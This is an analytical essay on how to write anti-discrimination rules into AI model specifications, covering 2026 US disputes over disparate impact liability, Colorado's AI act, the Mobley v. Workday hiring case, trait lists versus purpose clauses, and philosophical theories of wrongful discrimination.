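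In August 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, went further and gave up disparate impact claims altogether. Its *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and "Unfair Discrimination" Claims* gives two independent reasons. One is the constitutional objection. The other is that Congress never authorised the agency to bring such claims, either under the credit statute, which the FTC reads as covering only intentional discrimination, or under its general power to police "unfair" business practices. The FTC will still pursue lenders who discriminate intentionally, but it also agreed to relax obligations from earlier settlements, including two with car dealers.

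The agency's argument about the word "unfair" is also relevant to drafting a specification. Discrimination statutes name the traits and settings they cover, and the FTC considers the choice of traits one of the most important political decisions in such a law. Title VII, for example, forbids employers to discriminate by religion, but the part of the same act that covers federally funded programmes leaves religion out. Congress added sex to the housing statute in 1974, and disability and family status in 1988. A general ban on unfairness would let officials make those decisions case by case. This is a serious worry when an agency can punish people, but less so for a model that can only decline to help.

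Fourteen state attorneys general, including those of California, New York, Illinois and Massachusetts, responded to the federal government on 17 September 2026 in *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections*. They call disparate impact liability longstanding and constitutional, and say that neither a president nor an agency can rewrite a statute. They agree that the doctrine can expose disguised intent, but they also value it for catching unconscious prejudice and removing unintended barriers that businesses don't need.

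In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026), who chaired the EEOC from 2021 to 2025, replies to the argument about racial balancing. She points out that the law forbids only unjustified disparities, so an employer can comply by using a test that measures ability to do the job. In 2021 the EEOC obtained a settlement for women whom a trucking company had rejected because of a test it could not link to the work, although many of them had already driven trucks successfully. Her reply answers the claim that the law requires quotas. It is less convincing about what nervous employers will do, since proving that a test measures ability to do the job costs money and adjusting the results may be cheaper. *Ricci* shows that an employer can react this way, but one case can't show how often employers do.

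So far, case law has changed less than the government's position. *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (National Law Review, 2026) notes that the memo does not amend Title VII or end claims by private individuals or under state law, so a rejected applicant can still sue. But in *Antidiscrimination Law in an AI-Pervaded World*, Banks, Charles and colleagues (2026) expect the Supreme Court's recent decisions to put disparate-impact doctrine at risk. In *Louisiana v. Callais* (April 2026), the Court narrowed a voting rights provision that Congress had written to cover discriminatory results, and moved it much closer to a test of intent. In June, a majority referred for the first time to "our colorblind Constitution". Burrows responds that *Callais* concerned the deliberate use of race in drawing electoral districts, which has little to do with whether a hiring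 test is useful.

Both sides agree that Title VII protects majority groups too. In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), a heterosexual woman said that her employer had passed her over for promotion and then demoted her because of her sexuality. Lower courts had required extra evidence from her because she belonged to a majority group. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected that requirement because the statute protects every "individual" alike. The decision interprets Title VII, not the Equal Protection Clause. It concerns disparate treatment, but the Office of Legal Counsel argues that its reasoning extends to disparate impact, and Burrows also says that impact claims are open to people of every race and sex. A drafter who defers to American employment law therefore gets a rule that protects people of every race and sex equally, whichever side wins the dispute over disparate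 impact.

### Rules aimed at AI

In July 2025 President Trump signed the order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which covers the language models that federal agencies buy. It calls for models to be truthful and ideologically neutral, and names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of the dogma it is meant to keep out. Developers may not deliberately build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order does not define illegal discrimination, but someone could object under it to a clause written to protect low-status groups. Vendors can meet the order's transparency requirement by disclosing their specifications, which gives developers a practical reason to publish and explain such a clause.

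Colorado had gone in the opposite direction. Its 2024 AI Act required developers, and businesses using AI for important decisions, to take reasonable care to avoid "algorithmic discrimination", including unlawful disparate impact. It listed a dozen traits, including veteran status and limited English, plus any other class that state or federal law protects. In April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI challenged the act in court, mainly on free speech grounds, and the Justice Department sought to join the case with an equal protection argument (Alston & Bird, 2026). The state agreed to delay enforcement, and in May the legislature replaced the act before it took effect.

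Colorado's replacement act drops the duty to avoid algorithmic discrimination and the requirement that businesses run risk management programmes, according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), a critical account by a privacy group. It instead creates transparency and documentation duties, and new consumer rights, that apply when an automated tool materially influences an important decision. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) gives the starting date as 1 January 2027, unless xAI's lawsuit delays it. Holland & Knight (2026) point out that ordinary discrimination law still applies to these decisions, and that the new act voids any contract that would make someone else pay for a company's own discriminatory use of such a tool.

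Even the narrower act has drawn federal opposition. In July 2026 the FTC proposed to treat steering a model towards undisclosed ideological aims as a possible deception of consumers. PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026) reports that the proposal singles out Colorado's revised act as a law that could force companies into such steering. A developer that quietly adjusts its model's outputs to satisfy Colorado could therefore face action from the FTC.

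### Mobley v. Workday

The leading American case on AI hiring software raises several of these questions. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued the software company Workday in 2023 after applying unsuccessfully for more than 100 jobs with employers that used its products. In 2024 Judge Rita Lin let the case proceed on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent.

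On 22 June 2026 Judge Lin mostly refused to dismiss the latest version of the lawsuit against Workday, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). Workday had argued that California's discrimination law did not apply when it screened people outside the state for jobs outside the state. Lin held that the law could apply because Workday allegedly took part in the unlawful conduct from its California headquarters. She also allowed a claim under federal disability law that the software screens people out by "proxy indicators" of illness, such as gaps in their employment history. A filter for work gaps could therefore be illegal, but the plaintiffs still have to prove their allegations.

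Workday says its software looks only at job qualifications, not protected traits. That would be a good defense against a claim of disparate treatment, but not against one of disparate impact. The federal memo may not help the company much either, because it doesn't change age discrimination law, and more than 15,000 people have joined the age claim.

The company's more promising defence is that the plaintiffs lack evidence. On 10 November 2026 it asked Lin to stop applicants from suing as a group, as Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports. It argues that for most of the 15,000 there is no evidence that its AI features ever scored them, and that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data contained no ages. It adds that the plaintiffs describe the same rejection or silence from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and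 from nearly 500 that had not. That comparison proves little, because most job applications fail anyway and the company doesn't give rejection rates by age. The missing ages are a bigger problem for the plaintiffs, who need them for the first step of an impact claim. Lin will hear the motions on 9 March 2027.

### Whose law should the model follow?

A drafter can tell the model to follow local law, tell it to follow the strictest law everywhere, or give it a standard of its own.

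Following local law respects each legislature's choices and lets businesses do whatever is legal where they operate. But even with the user's location, a model might be unable to tell which law applies, since an employer, a vendor and an applicant may be in three different places. Law360's *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says* reports that when Workday argued that California's law did not apply to it, Lin replied that the company's position would subject it to "the laws of all 50 states and countries around the world". A model trained before June 2026 may also present the EEOC's guidelines as uncontested. Where the law permits or requires discrimination against a group, a clause that defers to the law does not protect that group.

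If a model applied the strictest law everywhere, it would not have to work out where everyone is, but it would forbid much that is legal. EU law stops insurers from charging men and women different premiums, while most American states allow it for car insurance, so the model would refuse ordinary work for an American insurer. A more serious problem is that laws can be strict in opposite directions. British law lets an employer choosing between equally qualified candidates prefer one from an under-represented group, but an American employer who did so would risk a lawsuit under Title VII.

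Banks and colleagues describe a similar conflict involving software. An employer finds that its screening model selects white applicants at a much higher rate than Black applicants, and retrains it to narrow the gap. Anyone worried about disparate impact would recommend this, but a court following *Ricci* might call it racial discrimination. Other scholars deny that such retraining classifies anyone by race. Until courts settle the point, it is unclear whether retraining the model or leaving it alone is the stricter course.

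A standard independent of law, such as the Human Rights Committee's test, stays the same across countries and changes of government, so an evaluator can test the model on the same cases everywhere. But it has less legitimacy than law, because a company would be deciding for millions of people a matter that legislatures normally decide. The model would also sometimes refuse lawful requests or help with unlawful ones. The standard needs an exception for legal duties as well. American law, for example, gives veterans an advantage in federal hiring, and a federal agency could not use a model for hiring if it ignored that advantage.

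This is probably the most workable starting point, because the model can apply the standard without first finding out where everyone is. But the exception for legal duties would not cover the preference that British law allows but does not require, which is also the problem with the word "required" in OpenAI's clause. An exception for everything the law allows would be too broad, because the standard would then add nothing to local law.

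## Writing the rule as a list of traits

A developer that wants its own standard still has to put it into words, and most people expect a list: do not treat people differently because of race, religion, sex and so on. A drafter has to make several decisions before such a list gives definite answers. Statutes offer plenty of lists to copy, but someone who copies one may make those decisions without noticing.

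### The case for a list

Lawyers usually discuss this choice as one between rules and standards. Louis Kaplow, a Harvard law professor and economist, gave an influential account of it in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992). A speed limit of 55 miles per hour is a rule because the legislature decides in advance how fast is too fast, while a ban on driving at an "excessive" speed is a standard because a court decides afterwards. For Kaplow, the only difference between the two is when the law's content is decided. Rules take more work to write, since the drafter has to think through cases that may never arise, but they are easier to obey and apply because drivers and judges don't have to work out the answer themselves. Rules are therefore the better choice when the same situation keeps coming up, and standards are better when situations are rare and varied.

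Ranking job applicants is a common task, and if a model does it a million times a month, a week spent deciding in advance whether pregnancy counts adds little work per ranking. But the effort of applying a standard, which Kaplow counts against standards, nearly disappears for a model, which needs seconds where a judge may need days. The case for a list therefore has to rest on the people around the model, who still need to know what it will do.

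A list of protected traits has advantages for employers, applicants and auditors. An employer can find out before building a hiring tool that it must not sort people by age. An applicant who sees "disability" on the list knows that she has grounds to complain. An auditor can write a swap test for each trait before seeing any decisions. The model is also harder to persuade, because if a user argues that people of some religion make bad tenants, the drafter has already ruled out religion as a reason to reject them.

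Courts make standards more predictable over time, because each ruling guides later cases. But a model's answer in one conversation doesn't bind it in the next. Unless the developer collects the hard cases and trains the model on the answers, a vague clause will stay about as vague however often the model applies it.

The usual complaint about rules is that they are crude. Duncan Kennedy, another Harvard law professor, wrote in 1976 that rules catch some innocent people, miss some guilty ones, and let a bad actor do anything just short of what is forbidden. Kaplow replied in effect that rules need not be crude, because a rule can have as many exceptions as its drafter wants. That is a good reply for cases the drafter can foresee, but it raises the question of how much detail a reader can follow, and there is now some evidence on that.

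### Choosing what goes on the list

The drafter can name the traits or refer to the law's list, as OpenAI's fairness clause and Anthropic's constitution do. Naming them lets an applicant or an auditor see what the rule covers without hiring a lawyer, but the list stays the same until the developer amends it. A drafter can also combine the two by naming a minimum and adding any trait that local law protects, as Colorado's repealed act did. The named traits then apply everywhere, and the model needs information about its location only to identify the others.

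A closed list is predictable, but it excludes any trait the drafter forgot. Many drafters avoid that by ending the list with "etc.", which helps only if readers can tell what the named traits have in common. OpenAI's rule on hateful content names race, religion, gender, sexual orientation and disability before its "etc." The common feature might be a history of persecution, which would add caste but not parental status. It might instead be protection by statute, which would support adding parental status, since American housing law protects families with children. It can't be that the traits are fixed at birth, because people can change their religion. Without a stated test for additions, an open list loses most of the predictability that was the reason for having a list.

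The drafter must also decide whether each trait protects everyone or only a disadvantaged group, and the answer can differ by trait. American disability law does not let people without a disability complain that an employer favoured someone who has one, and British law has a similar limit. Providing a ramp or extra time in a test treats people differently because of disability, so a ban that protected everyone equally would forbid it. Even a drafter who firmly believes that the rule on race should protect everyone will therefore probably want the rule on disability to protect only disabled people.

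A list of traits also leaves open what each trait covers. In 2010 a company in Alabama withdrew a job offer from Chastity Jones, a Black woman, because she would not cut off her dreadlocks. A federal appeals court held in 2016 that this was not racial discrimination, reasoning that Title VII protects traits people cannot change and that people choose their hairstyles. Three years later California amended its own employment law to define race as including hair texture and hairstyles such as braids, locks and twists. Both laws list race, but an applicant like Jones would be protected under California's and not under Title VII as that court read it. The scope of "religion" can be unclear too. In Britain, where the statute covers "religion or belief", an employment tribunal held in 2020 that ethical veganism qualifies.

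A clause that made all these choices might look like this:

> When you help decide who gets a job, a home or credit, do not treat anyone better or worse because of race, religion, sex, age, disability or having children at home. Race includes hair texture and hairstyles associated with a race. Religion includes having no religion. You may give a disabled person extra help. This list is complete.

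It is more definite than anything the two companies have published on the subject, and it already takes five sentences. Defining exactly what all six traits cover would take a page or more.

### Does more detail make readers agree?

Berlin and Swanda (2026), in *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, tested how much a long definition helps with content labelling, in which a reader decides whether a conversation belongs to a category such as harassment. They work at Cisco, a network equipment company that also sells filters for AI systems. For each category, they compared a one-paragraph definition with a long document they had written. The harassment document runs to more than 300 lines and includes required elements, exclusions, rulings on borderline cases and worked examples.

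Six models labelled real ChatGPT conversations under both versions. For each category, the sample had 200 conversations that looked harmful and 1,000 that did not, which Berlin and Swanda reweighted to match ordinary traffic. Each model judged separately whether the user intended harm and whether harmful material appeared. Berlin and Swanda then measured how often two models labelled the same conversation differently.

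With the paragraph on harassment, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 disagreed about the user's intent in 24.1 of every 1,000 conversations. The rate fell to 1.0 with the long document. For GPT-5.4 Mini, a smaller model, it fell from 22.9 to 0.4, the paper's headline 57-fold reduction. The 0.4 figure has a margin of error of 0.3, so the exact multiple is very uncertain, but the fall is large and appears in most comparisons.

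The hate speech result matters more here because that is the category that depends on a list of traits. The gain was smaller, mainly because there was less disagreement to remove. Disagreements between GPT-5.4 and Opus on intent fell from 2.7 to 0.4 per 1,000. Disagreements between Gemini 3.1 and Opus on content fell from 2.5 to 1.7 per 1,000, but the margins were about 2, so that change could be chance. Berlin and Swanda explain that most definitions can capture the category in a sentence.

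Yet the short definitions they compared don't cover the same traits. OpenAI's includes caste, Meta's adds serious disease, and Cisco's adds socioeconomic class. One from MLCommons, an industry group that runs benchmarks, doesn't list protected traits and instead gives profession, political affiliation and criminal history as examples of traits that people are allowed to insult. Readers probably agreed so often because few real conversations involve the traits that the definitions treat differently. The choice of traits still matters a great deal to people with serious diseases, even though they account for little of the traffic.

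In the same study, three human annotators and three models read the same long documents and labelled 392 conversations from HarmBench, a set of harmful requests that researchers use to test models. The humans fell short of unanimous agreement in 30.1 percent of cases on non-violent crime and 23.0 percent on hate speech, compared with 8.4 and 13.5 percent for the models. The crime document explicitly covered piracy, but when a user asked how to download a copyrighted film for free, three of the four annotators who labelled that request did not mark it. They seem to have followed their own sense of what counts as crime. This is decent evidence for Kaplow's side of the argument. A rule with many exceptions may be too much for a person to hold in mind, but the stronger models could apply one. The weakest model, GPT-5.4 Nano, could not. When it disagreed with Opus, it had flagged too much 93 percent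 of the time, often because it matched a keyword and missed the exclusion that followed.

Recognising a trait is the part of judging discrimination most like content labelling. A model that has read a ruling on hairstyles will probably apply it the same way to each applicant, and so will a competitor's model. But labellers need only the conversation in front of them, while an employer's filter may be unlawful because pass rates differ between groups, which no single conversation shows. Berlin and Swanda also tested only content moderation, and their models were given the whole document for each decision. A developer who instead trains a model on a specification can't assume that it will recall any given line.

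The argument for lists has two further limits. The study compared long documents with short ones, and the long ones mixed definitions with examples and reasons, so a long principle with similar examples and reasons might have done as well. Models can also agree perfectly and still be inaccurate, if the list they apply leaves out people it should protect. The first version of the harassment document missed 65 percent of the HarmBench cases that the human labels counted as harassment, largely because it excluded political criticism and so let through requests to invent defamatory stories about named politicians.

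### Two advertisements for a room in Brooklyn

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) gives two examples that show how much a model's response can depend on which traits are listed. In the first, a user asks for a classified advertisement for a roommate in Brooklyn, "someone fun and active", and adds "No white people". The model should write the advertisement without the exclusion and explain that including it would be discriminatory. The other request is identical except that it ends "No parents". The model should write that advertisement as asked, and a refusal counts as a violation.

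OpenAI puts the first example under its rule on hateful content towards protected groups, which users cannot override. This partly clarifies what "protected groups" means, because white people evidently count as one. The example about the parents falls under a weaker rule against gratuitous abuse, which users can switch off.

A drafter might expect American housing law to support this distinction. It doesn't. The text of the Fair Housing Act on govinfo, the federal government's publishing site, forbids refusing to rent a dwelling because of race, colour, religion, sex, familial status or national origin. "Familial status" means, roughly, having a child under 18 at home, being pregnant or being in the process of getting custody. A separate provision, also on govinfo, forbids making or publishing an advertisement for a rental that indicates a preference based on a similar list, which includes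 disability. If the person placing the advertisement were a landlord looking for a tenant, "No parents" would break federal law in most cases. (A parent whose children have grown up could not complain, since familial status doesn't cover her.)

The rule on advertisements also covers some owners who are exempt from the rule on refusing tenants. The act's exemption for small buildings lets an owner who lives in a building with no more than four units turn away families with children, but the owner still may not advertise that preference. Advertising it is that owner's only unlawful step, and it is the step a model would help with.

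The Fair Housing Act has been held not to cover the choice of a roommate. The main decision is *Fair Housing Council v. Roommate.com, LLC* (2012), from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Two fair housing groups had sued a website that, by the court's account, required users to disclose their sex, sexual orientation and familial status and matched them on that basis. The court read "dwelling" in the act to mean an independent living unit, which excludes a bedroom in a shared flat. It asked whether a bottom bunk and half a wardrobe would also have to count if a bedroom did. On the court's reading, the act stops "at the front door" and doesn't regulate how people choose whom to share a home with.

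The court's other reasons concerned privacy and safety. A woman may want a female roommate because they will share a bathroom, and the Ninth Circuit also gave the example of an Orthodox Jew who wants someone with the same dietary rules. The decision covers what people may advertise as well as whom they may choose, as Harvard Law School's *Ninth Circuit holds that the Fair Housing Act does not regulate roommate* notes. It does not bind courts in Brooklyn, which is in a different federal circuit, though they may well find it persuasive. An 1866 civil rights statute also bars racial discrimination in renting. It has no written exception for shared homes, and how it applies to a spare room is unsettled.

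New York City adds age, citizenship status, sexual orientation, lawful occupation, source of income and partnership status to the federal traits, according to The Habitat Group's *Make Sure Your Advertising Complies with Fair Housing Laws* (2013), a trade article for landlords. City and state law both protect families with children, but both make an exception for someone who rents out a room in their own home. The city's exception does not extend to publicly assisted housing. The exceptions appear in the same provisions as the bans on discriminatory advertising, so they seem to cover the advertisement too.

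| List that the drafter copies | "No white people" | "No parents" |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's rule on hateful content | Barred | Allowed, according to OpenAI's example |
| Title VII (employment) | Barred | Allowed |
| Fair Housing Act, traits only | Barred | Barred, for parents with children at home |
| Fair Housing Act, as the Ninth Circuit reads it | Allowed | Allowed |
| New York City, traits only | Barred | Barred, for parents with children at home |
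| New York City, with its exception for rooms | Allowed | Allowed |
| Britain's Equality Act, with its exception for small shared homes | Barred | Allowed |

With their exceptions included, the American housing laws treat the two advertisements alike, although the 1866 statute may distinguish between them. OpenAI's two answers are closest to British law. The Equality Act does not protect parents as such when they look for housing, and it lets people who share their home turn others away on most grounds, but not because of race.

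OpenAI's answers may still be right. A company may decline to write racial exclusions that the law tolerates, and most people would find "No white people" more objectionable than "No parents", which someone may write only because the flat is small and the walls are thin. But a model might conclude from these two examples that excluding parents is acceptable and then help a landlord break federal law, unless it also applies OpenAI's separate rule against facilitating illegal acts. The examples also don't settle whether a model should write "No men", which is probably the most common request of this kind and is one of the Ninth Circuit's own examples. Gender is on OpenAI's list, but a woman who wants a female roommate isn't expressing hatred of anyone.

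The sample clause above would do no better. Choosing a roommate helps decide who gets a home, so the clause bars both advertisements and the woman's as well. An exception for people choosing whom to live with would allow all three. The drafter would have to add a sentence excluding race from the exception to get OpenAI's results.

### Combinations of traits

Even a list with perfect definitions can fail to protect people who belong to two of its groups at once. In *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors* (1976), five Black women challenged a system under which the company laid off its newest workers first. General Motors had hired no Black women before 1964, and all those it hired after 1970 lost their jobs in a recession. A federal court in Missouri found no sex discrimination because the company had hired white women before 1964. It told the plaintiffs to pursue their race claim in another lawsuit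 and refused to let them combine the two claims. The judge wrote that recognising new classes by "permutation and combination" would open Pandora's box. The appeals court also rejected the women's challenge to the seniority system, but did not fully endorse this reasoning.

Kimberlé Crenshaw, a law professor, made the case famous in *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex* (1989), the article that introduced the term "intersectionality". She argued that the court protected Black women only to the extent that their experience matched that of Black men or of white women. She compared a Black woman facing discrimination to someone standing at a crossroads, who can be hit by traffic from either road or from both, and who should not have to prove which car injured her before anyone will treat her.

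An auditor who checks one trait at a time can miss a disparity that affects people with a particular combination of traits. Suppose 100 white men, 100 white women, 100 Black men and 100 Black women apply for work, and the employer selects 42 of the Black women and 60 people from each of the other groups. The selection rate is 51 percent for women and 60 percent for men, a ratio of 0.85. The ratio for Black applicants compared with white applicants is also 0.85. Both ratios are above the 0.8 threshold that American guidelines use, but the ratio for Black women compared with any other group is 0.70.

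The judge was worried about the number of combinations, which does grow quickly. Six traits with three values each produce 3^6 = 729 combinations, and religion and national origin each have far more than three values. Some lawmakers and judges have responded by limiting combined claims to two traits. An American trial court did so in 1986. The section of Britain's Equality Act on combined discrimination has the same limit, but successive governments did not bring that section into force for more than a decade.

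The number is mostly not a problem for someone writing a specification, though, because adding "alone or in combination" after the list removes the need for 729 entries. In 1980, a federal appeals court interpreted the word "or" in Title VII's list to the same effect, as covering discrimination on any or all of the traits. Without such words, a model could repeat the reasoning in *DeGraffenreid* and tell a Black woman that an employer who hires Black men and white women has treated her fairly.

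A swap test of the model can cover every combination, because a program can produce 729 versions of one application and submit each of them twenty times, for 14,580 answers in all. Testing with real applicants is harder, because a thousand of them leave fewer than two people per combination on average. An auditor who tests all 729 groups at the usual 5 percent threshold should also expect about 36 false alarms from a fair employer. Taking the traits two at a time gives 135 groups with an average of 111 people in each, which is enough to detect a large gap like the one above, though not most small ones.

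## Writing the rule as a statement of purpose

The main attraction of putting the purpose into the rule is that a model can apply that purpose to combinations of traits, and to kinds of people, that the drafter never considered. The court in *DeGraffenreid* applied its list of traits one at a time and dismissed the five Black women's claim. A judge who had asked what the list was for would have found the claim harder to dismiss.

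The drafter of a purpose clause has to say what the purpose is. "Avoid unfair discrimination" doesn't, because "unfair" only means the discrimination is wrong, and the model still has to work out why. The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart thought that anyone who regulates the future has two handicaps, "relative ignorance of fact" and "relative indeterminacy of aim". Caputo (2026), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, quotes him because AI developers face the same two handicaps. Ignorance of fact is the bigger problem for a list, because its drafter can't foresee every trait that will matter. A purpose clause is easier to apply to new facts, but only if its drafter has settled the aim.

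The relevance principle and Fiss's principle about disadvantaged groups are two possible aims. Some scholars look for others by working backwards from the statutes. Foran (2022), in *Grounding unlawful discrimination*, tries to work out what the law is for by asking what the listed traits have in common. Other scholars start with cases that seem wrong and try to explain them.

### Three more accounts of the wrong

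Hellman argues in *When is Discrimination Wrong?* that distinguishing between people is wrong when it demeans any of those it affects, which means treating them as less than moral equals. On her account, demeaning people requires both having power over them and sending a message that others can read in the act, and that message depends on history. A Times Higher Education review of her book, also titled *When is Discrimination Wrong?*, gives the example of an admissions officer who rejects applicants whose first names begin with D because a study found that such students get more D grades. This is foolish, but it doesn't demean an applicant called David, because people with his name have no history of being mistreated for their initial. The officer's intention doesn't affect whether the rejection is demeaning.

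Philosophers have questioned whether demeaning someone requires power over them, and whether a demeaning message is wrong in itself. A male student who keeps a woman out of a study group because of her sex seems to demean her, although he has no power over her. A tourist who repeats a foreign slur without understanding it, and without hurting anyone, seems to do nothing wrong, so perhaps the message matters only because harm or contempt usually comes with it. Sangiuliano sets out both objections in *Discrimination*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The tourist case isn't much of a problem for a drafter, who can use any test that picks out most of the wrongful cases.

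Sophia Moreau, a philosopher at the University of Toronto, thinks some discrimination takes away what she calls deliberative freedom. *The Relevance of Deliberative Freedom* defines this as the freedom to decide how to live without having to treat a personal trait, or other people's assumptions about it, as a drawback, and without having the trait always in mind. Her best example is the Colorado baker who refused to make a wedding cake for two men, Craig and Mullins. Another bakery then gave them a free cake, but they did not feel this put things right. Moreau thinks this is because the refusal had forced them to think about their sexuality when ordering a cake, which a free cake could not undo.

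People don't always have a right to this freedom. As Sangiuliano summarises Moreau's view, their claim to it is stronger when the burden comes from other people's assumptions than when it comes from their own choices, and it fails if meeting it would set back others' interests too much. Moreau also recognises two other wrongs, subordination and denying people a good they need to be, and be seen as, equals.

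In *A Theory of Discrimination Law*, Khaitan (2015) compares discrimination law in five jurisdictions and concludes that its purpose is to remove "abiding, pervasive, and substantial relative group disadvantage". This explains why discrimination law doesn't cover firing someone for being a Sagittarius but may penalise an employer for requiring a college degree. Khaitan values this goal because it helps people lead flourishing lives, and doesn't treat equality between groups as an end in itself.

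Khaitan's view is close to anti-subordination, but he separates the goal of the law from the duties it imposes on particular people, such as employers and landlords. The goal describes what a whole body of law should achieve over time. The duties are a means to that goal, and they apply only where they don't burden people unduly. A drafter who turns the goal into an instruction for a model is using it for a purpose Khaitan did not design it for.

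### The career-gap case

Suppose an employer tells a hiring assistant to prefer applicants without career gaps and gives no reason. Different one-sentence statements of the anti-discrimination rule's purpose lead to different results here.

| Purpose | Instruction to the model | The career-gap preference |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Treat people differently only for reasons that bear on the decision. | Acceptable if a gap predicts something about the work |
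| Low standing | Do not deepen the disadvantage of a group that already has low standing. | Objectionable, because it hits women harder |
| Hellman | Do not draw distinctions that mark some people as worth less than others. | Probably acceptable |
| Moreau | Do not make people pay, in the choices that shape their lives, for a trait or for what others assume about it, unless the alternative costs others too much. | Objectionable unless the employer has a strong need |
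| Khaitan | Help to reduce large and lasting disadvantages of one group relative to another, without unduly burdening whoever has to decide. | Objectionable if a less harmful test would do |

Hellman's sentence is the most permissive here because few people would read a preference for unbroken careers as an insult to women. The result changes if the employer explains that it doesn't want mothers who have lost their edge. Moreau regards the permissive result as a weakness in Hellman's theory. In *Discrimination Subordination And Deliberative Freedom A Reply To Critics Book Forum* (2020), she discusses universities that hold meetings from four to six in the afternoon, when whoever looks after the children has to leave. Nobody meant to exclude women. When universities chose those hours, nearly all professors were men who did not have to worry about childcare, and the practice still looked neutral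 after that changed. Moreau uses the example to explain how a practice can subordinate people without any demeaning message. A preference for unbroken careers works in much the same way, and it also disadvantages people who decide to have children.

The instructions also protect different people. Imagine a woman who spent three years raising her children, a man who did the same, and a man who spent a year sailing. The sentences about low standing and relative disadvantage help the mother. They help the father only if the model drops the preference for everyone, since it could also comply by ignoring gaps only for women. Moreau's sentence plausibly gives the father a claim of his own, because employers may assume that a man who stayed at home isn't serious about work. The sailor has a claim only under the relevance principle, and only if his year away has no bearing on the job.

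Suppose the employer has records that link long gaps to more mistakes at work. The relevance principle then allows the preference. Moreau's and Khaitan's sentences require the model to weigh the mistakes against the harm. The sentence about low standing still forbids the preference because it has no exception for good reasons. Most drafters would probably want to add one.

The model also needs different facts to apply each one. It needs the employer's records to tell whether a gap predicts mistakes, and it needs to know the country and the trade to tell whether women are behind in an occupation. A single conversation may not provide either. Hellman's test depends mainly on how people understand words and customs, which is what a language model learns best, so it may be the easiest of the five to apply even though it catches the least in this case. Much of the disagreement disappears if the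 model can ask a question, because a sensible first step under the relevance principle, and under Moreau's and Khaitan's sentences, is to ask why gaps matter and suggest a skills test.

### Whose purpose?

A common objection is that any such purpose is politically contested. Someone who thinks the law should ignore the standing of groups will see Khaitan's sentence as a political programme, and President Trump's order on "woke AI" gives that person a basis for complaint when a federal agency buys the model. The usual reply is that a list has a purpose too. Foran points out that much of the justification for discrimination law lies in the choice of protected grounds, and Khaitan says any theory of this law must explain how legislators select them. Writing the purpose down at least lets people criticise it.

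This reply misses an advantage of lists. People can agree that an employer must not reject Black applicants while disagreeing about why, some because race is irrelevant to the job and others because of the history of caste. Cass Sunstein, one of the two legal theorists Caputo mainly relies on, calls this an incompletely theorised agreement. A legislature can pass a list on that basis, but a purpose clause requires everyone to choose a reason. This is a good objection to a purpose clause if a company wants broad public acceptance for its rule. It is weaker against the relevance principle, which people on both sides accept for most decisions, than against a clause about group disadvantage.

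Another difficulty is that someone must decide which groups are subordinated, and statistics alone can't settle that. Sangiuliano notes that low intelligence correlates with poverty, yet few people would call it discrimination when a university turns down weak candidates. The relevant groups can also change with the complaint. If the complaint is the subordination of Indigenous people in Canada, Moreau compares them with everyone else. If the complaint is that reserves lack clean water, she separates women from men, because some Indigenous women have a cultural role as keepers of the water, which they cannot fulfil without clean water. A model given a statement of purpose can make that adjustment without a list of trait combinations, but only if it has information about that role.

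Deliberative freedom seems to avoid the question, since a person can lack it whatever the rank of their group. Hellman doubts this. She welcomed the theory's variety in *Moreau's Pluralism about Discrimination* (Hellman, 2020), but she has also argued that the theory depends mostly on the idea of subordination. Whether people have to keep a trait in mind wherever they go depends on how often others hold it against them, and that happens mostly to members of low-status groups. Moreau replies that we may need to understand the group's position to judge the weight of the burden, but that the complaint is still about the lost freedom. She may be right philosophically, but a model applying her sentence will still have to determine which traits carry such a burden. The drafter can specify this by naming some groups in advance, which makes the clause partly a list.

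A purpose defined in terms of groups can also fail to cover a wrong to an individual. Suppose a nursery rejects a man because parents prefer women. This doesn't seem to deepen the disadvantage of a low-status group, and it slightly narrows men's lead in employment. But he was denied a job because of his sex, and under the Supreme Court's decision in *Ames*, American law would treat his claim like anyone else's. Moreau's sentence covers this case better, since other people's assumptions about men and small children have kept him out of a career he wanted.

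In Sangiuliano's purer version of the problem, a man fires a woman because he dislikes women, persuades everyone that her work was poor, and never reveals his motive. She finds a better-paid job, and the episode makes no difference to women as a group. Most people still think he wronged her. A defender of group-based purposes can reply, implausibly, that the case shows only his bad character. The philosopher Richard Arneson gives a more interesting reply, that we should forbid discrimination even where it does no harm, because people who judge case by case which acts are harmless will do more damage than people who follow the rule. If Arneson is right, someone who cares only about harm has a reason to want a fairly rigid rule. Whether his argument applies to models depends on how well they judge individual cases.

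### How models fill a vague word

Caputo compares a model to a judge deciding a new case. The judge looks at the rules and precedents, and if several answers fit them equally well, chooses between them by considering justice or policy. Caputo also draws on Ronald Dworkin, who held that judges should read the law in light of the principles that best fit and justify it. Caputo connects Dworkin's view to training a model on written principles, and Sunstein's account of reasoning by analogy to training on decided cases. When the written rule doesn't settle a case, a model draws on patterns in its training data. If the drafter has written only "fair", those patterns will largely determine what counts as fair.

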